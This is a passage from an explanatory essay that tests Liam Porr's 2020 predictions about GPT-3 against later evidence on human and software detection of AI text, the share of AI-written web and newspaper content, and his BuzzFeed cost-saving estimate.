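In his confession, Porr predicted that GPT-3 would save large publishers millions of dollars. He also wrote that after "very minor editing", such as cutting irrelevant passages and adding a conclusion, "people don't stand a chance of telling the difference". He told Hao that a "flood of mediocre blog content" was possible. By late 2026 there was plenty of evidence about whether readers could tell the difference and how much mediocre content was being published, but much less about whether publishers had saved money.

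### Whether readers can tell

OpenAI had already tested whether people could recognise GPT-3's unedited writing. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Tom Brown and colleagues' paper introducing GPT-3, describes an experiment in which the model wrote an article of about 200 words for each of 25 headlines from the news site newser.com. About 80 Americans saw either the generated article or the original and rated how likely it was that a machine had written it. A program selected the outputs, so nobody could pick the best one the way Porr did.

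Participants judged GPT-3's articles correctly 52 percent of the time, excluding "I don't know" answers, when guessing would give 50 percent. They were right 86 percent of the time about articles from a deliberately bad model, so they were evidently paying attention. Accuracy on GPT-3 was again 52 percent for news articles of about 500 words. Readers of short news texts already did little better than guessing before Porr made his prediction.

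Most later experiments with ordinary readers gave similar results. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants judged AI-written self-descriptions with 50 to 52 percent accuracy. It also cites other research in which training raised accuracy only to about 55 percent. Knowing the subject doesn't seem to help much. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a test in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57 percent of the AI-written academic texts and 64 percent of the human ones.

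In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), Loth, Kappes and Pahl collected 2,318 judgments of news texts from 1,054 people and concluded that humans cannot reliably tell machine-written texts from human ones. The evidence is weaker than the number of participants suggests, because about 98 percent of the texts came from language models, and there were probably fewer than 50 judgments of human texts for comparison. The experiment does show that people rarely recognised the machine texts, since the average rating for each of the six models was near the middle of the scale. But the newest model, GPT-4o, was already old by 2026.

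People who often write with language models are far better at recognizing machine-written articles. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired nine people to judge whether nonfiction articles were written by a human or by AI. Half the articles came from American newspapers and magazines, and a model wrote the other half, using the same titles and subtitles and aiming for the same lengths. Four participants who never used language models for writing flagged about 57 percent of the AI articles, but also 52 percent of the human ones. The five who often used them flagged 93 percent of the AI articles and 4 percent of the human ones. Over five rounds with 300 articles, the majority vote of these five was wrong only once.

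The five were a small, selected group. After one participant scored almost perfectly in a first trial, the researchers recruited four more people with similar backgrounds. The majority vote also hid individual failures. One of the five caught only 17 percent of the articles by o1-pro, an OpenAI reasoning model, and none when the researchers had prompted it to sound more human.

Frequent users probably do better because they have seen enough AI text to recognize the patterns that recur in it. A word like "crucial" is weak evidence in one article, but someone who edits model output every day learns how often it turns up. The five frequent users mentioned such words most often, followed by formulaic structure, including vaguely optimistic conclusions. The inexperienced readers wrongly took any unusual word or neutral tone as a sign of AI. They also expected humans to write more grammatically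 than machines, although humans make more grammatical errors.

This makes one of Porr's edits less useful than it was in 2020. He corrected GPT-3's grammar because mistakes might have given it away, but a reader who knows that newer models rarely make such mistakes would not take correct grammar as a sign of a human author. Hardly anyone had that kind of experience with AI writing in July 2020, though a few Hacker News commenters guessed correctly. Porr's readers also had no warning that the posts might be machine-written. Participants in an experiment know that some texts may be, so their scores may overstate how often people notice AI writing in everyday reading.

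Some readers could still recognise AI writing in 2026. In *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026), one informed reader judged 120 introductions to research articles, half of them written by Anthropic's Claude. The reader classified 108 correctly, mistaking six of Claude's for human writing and six human ones for AI writing. The result comes from only one person, but it is hard to reconcile with Porr's claim that people don't stand a chance.

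Tests of detection software come closer than the reading experiments to Porr's method, in which a person trims a generated text and writes an ending, but their results are mixed. *LLMTrace* (2025) reports that detectors did significantly worse when a person had edited the AI text by hand. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran two detectors on 258 texts that people had written with a model, which typically supplied about three quarters of the text. One detector flagged 94 percent of them and the other 34 percent. Light editing can therefore evade some detectors, but not reliably.

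### How large the flood is

Visokay and colleagues also made the broadest measurement of AI text on the web, using Common Crawl, a public archive that saves copies of web pages roughly once a month. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, uses English pages from the same archive. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) covers online newspapers. All three teams used detectors from the company Pangram, where some of the newspaper researchers work.

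| Study | Sample | Detector | Share with AI text | Known errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | 5.1 million pages in all languages, 2019–2026 | Open Pangram, plus Binoculars for pages with English | About 24 percent in August 2026, after correction | Open Pangram flagged 4.5 percent of English-only pages from before 2022 and missed about 27 percent of fully AI-written English test texts |
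| Bestvater and colleagues | 490,000 English pages, 2021–2026 | Open Pangram, with a different cutoff | 10 percent in July 2026 | Flagged about 1 percent of pages from before ChatGPT |
| Russell and colleagues | 186,507 articles from 1,528 US newspapers, summer 2025 | Pangram 2.0 | 9.1 percent | Wrongly flags 0.001 percent of human news texts according to Pangram; an outside test found 0.08 percent for human texts |

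Because detectors make errors in both directions, the share of pages they flag differs from the true share:

flagged share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

If 24 percent of pages were AI-written, a detector with a detection rate of 72.5 percent and a false-positive rate of 4.5 percent would flag 20.8 percent of all pages. Researchers who know the error rates can work back from the flagged share to estimate the true share. Visokay and colleagues used a more detailed version of this calculation, with false-positive rates that varied by language, text length and type of site. The correction matters most for bilingual pages, because Open Pangram flagged 28.5 percent of those from before 2022, when there was hardly any AI text.

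The two web studies differ widely on English. Visokay and colleagues put the share at 32.8 percent of English-only pages, more than three times Pew's figure from a month earlier. Applying the same detection rate to Pew's figure would raise it only to about 13 percent. The cutoff probably explains much of the remaining gap. Pew's cutoff, chosen to match the results of Pangram's commercial detector, flagged far fewer old pages, so it probably also missed more pages lightly edited with AI. The studies also prepared pages differently. Visokay and colleagues extracted the main text and dropped pages with fewer than 500 characters, while Pew used the whole body text. The English share is probably between a tenth and a third, depending on how much AI editing a page needs to be counted.

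Both studies found rapid growth, and Pew's figure is much higher for recent writing. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, 35 percent showed signs of AI, although only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a publication date. The marketing firm Graphite estimated that AI wrote about half of new English articles, with little change since early 2025, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). Even if that level holds, AI's share of the whole web could keep growing, because each year's new pages join older ones that people wrote.

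Porr expected a flood of generated posts because they are so easy to make, and most of the growth has come from small sites. Visokay and colleagues sorted domains by how many other well-linked domains link to them. The two least-linked groups, which include small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, account for about 79 percent of the increase since December 2021. The study doesn't measure blogs separately, and because it groups pages by domain, it would have counted Adolos with everything else on Substack.

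An older estimate covers writing closer to Porr's genre. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites research that put the AI share at roughly 40 percent on Medium, where Porr had looked for headlines, and on the question site Quora. The same research found only about 2.5 percent among 982,000 Reddit posts from January 2022 to July 2024.

*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) examines 223,775 Reddit comments from 149 communities. After ChatGPT's release, machine-written comments fell by 5.7 percent in communities where people seek information, relative to other communities. This is evidence against a surge of AI answers specific to the communities where people ask questions, but it doesn't measure how much AI text there was on Reddit overall.

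Porr thought that publishers of factual material were "(probably) safe" because GPT-3 was weak at logic, but in the newspaper study, weather articles had the highest average AI likelihood, at 27.7 percent, followed by science and technology at 16.1 percent. Detector error can't account for much of this. The detector flagged about 17,000 of the 186,507 articles. If people had written them all, it would have flagged only about 150, even at the higher false-positive rate in the table. Porr was right about the weakness, since Russell and colleagues found invented claims in 41 percent of AI-generated articles, but he was wrong to think it would keep newspapers from using AI. Of 200 flagged articles that the researchers checked by hand, only seven disclosed the use of AI.

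The Hacker News guidelines now include the rule "Don't post generated comments or AI-edited comments." AIToolly's *Hacker News Updates Guidelines* (2026) dates the rule to 11 March 2026. The moderator dang had written earlier that the site never allowed generated comments, and linked to a statement from August 2020, the month of Porr's confession. At that time he was reluctant to add a formal rule, partly because he thought users were handling the problem well. The rule applies to comments, so it would not by itself have kept out Porr's post about overthinking, which was an article on another site.

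AI has also become a dominant subject on Hacker News. In *How much of HN is AI?*, the blogger lcamtuf looked at the top five stories for each day of February 2026 and found news about language models on all but three days. The count is based on the stories' subjects, and people may have written many of them.

It is harder to establish whether the flood is mediocre. Detectors estimate whether a person or an AI wrote a page, not how good it is, and many human pages are mediocre too. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites a poetry experiment in which readers rated AI poems higher than human ones for rhythm and beauty. A rising share of AI pages also doesn't prove that there is more to read, because some of them replace pages that people would otherwise have written.

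### The BuzzFeed calculation

Porr used the online publisher BuzzFeed to estimate how much a media company could save. He guessed that it had 400 writers and that GPT-3 could help half of them. If those 200 became 50 percent more productive, 133 people could do the same work (200 ÷ 1.5). Cutting the other 67 jobs, at an average salary of $42,000, would save about $2.8 million a year, which Porr rounded to $3 million.

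Porr admitted that the number of writers was a guess, and the productivity gain was an assumption. If GPT-3 had made the 200 writers five times as fast, as Porr thought it had done for him, 40 people could have done the work, saving about $6.7 million. He left out the cost of the model and the time needed to check its articles. But he also counted only base salaries, and employees cost more than that.

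Porr later gave Smith a second version of the estimate, in which making half of 700 writers 50 percent more efficient would save "upwards of $3 million". At the original salary, the saving would be about $4.9 million. Porr may have used a lower salary or repeated the earlier total from memory.

Porr's most doubtful assumption was that BuzzFeed would earn the same revenue as long as it published the same number of articles. A reader replied under his post that if publishers could produce five times as much, five times as many pages would compete for the same attention, at a time when advertising rates were already low.

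As a simplified example, suppose a publisher produces 100 of the 1,000 articles in a market, and readers divide their attention evenly among them. If its competitors use AI to publish 50 percent more, there will be 1,450 articles, and the publisher's share of attention will fall from 10 percent to 6.9 percent. If the total advertising money in the market stayed the same, the publisher would lose about 31 percent of its revenue. For a publisher with revenue of $100 million a year, a loss of 2.8 percent would be enough to cancel Porr's saving.

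Readers don't divide their attention evenly, and an established publisher has regular visitors whom a new site lacks. The growth of AI text on sites with few links to them suggests that many of the extra pages draw few readers away from BuzzFeed. Even so, the reply is right that the calculation has a gap. One publisher that adopts AI early may keep the saving, but if all publishers adopt it, competition may force them to pass much of the saving on to advertisers or spend it on extra articles.

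BuzzFeed announced in January 2023 that it would use OpenAI's technology for quizzes and personalised content, though this was not the use Porr had calculated. Fortune (2023) reported that the share price rose by as much as 150 percent that day, helped by news that Meta would pay BuzzFeed millions of dollars to bring more creators to its platforms. The rise reflects only what investors hoped for. *Publishers Embrace Text Generation* describes the quizzes as light reading in a constrained format. A quiz that adapts to each user is a new product, so its launch is little evidence of whether 133 writers could replace 200.

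Porr doubted that BuzzFeed would make its writers use GPT-3, because he expected them to resist. He thought small new companies would benefit more. The newspaper study offers limited support for the idea that small publishers would use AI more. AI use was 9.3 percent at papers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7 percent at larger ones. But many small papers belong to chains, and the study did not measure what they saved.

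By the time Porr spoke to Smith, he was more hopeful for writers. He predicted that AI would produce the mediocre but necessary content, which would "raise the bar for content" because people would expect more from a human. Smith wasn't convinced and wondered whether readers would see so much mediocre writing that they would forget what good writing is like.

Porr's mechanism works only if readers know which texts people wrote. Most can't tell by reading, and the newspapers rarely told them. Writers may instead face demands to prove they wrote their own work. Visokay and colleagues describe how the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review in October 2026. The review followed a journalist's report that commercial detection software had classified almost the whole story as AI-written. The author denied using AI, and the organisers had not announced a conclusion when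 the researchers wrote about the case.

### Disinformation and the problem of an audience

When GPT-3 appeared, experts worried more about mass-produced disinformation than about self-help blogs, although OpenAI's review of misuse in 2022 also found spam for dubious medical products. The worry had some basis. *Machines in the Crowd?* cites an analysis of 15 million news articles in which the AI-generated proportion had grown by 57 percent on mainstream sites and by 474 percent on misinformation and propaganda sites by mid-2023. These are relative increases, so a site where the proportion grew by about 474 percent, from 1 percent to 5.7 percent, would still have published mostly human writing.

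People also find such text believable. Loth and colleagues cite an experiment by Kreps, McCain and Brundage in which participants found political messages from a GPT model as credible as those written by journalists. In Loth and colleagues' own experiment, participants rated machine-written and human-written news as about equally legitimate.

But convincing text does not guarantee readers. Porr could produce an article in minutes, yet only one of his posts is known to have found a large audience, and it did so through the front page of Hacker News. A propagandist with the same model would also have to reach readers through an existing following, paid promotion or fake accounts. Platforms can look for fake accounts by their behaviour, even when nothing in the text shows that a machine wrote it.
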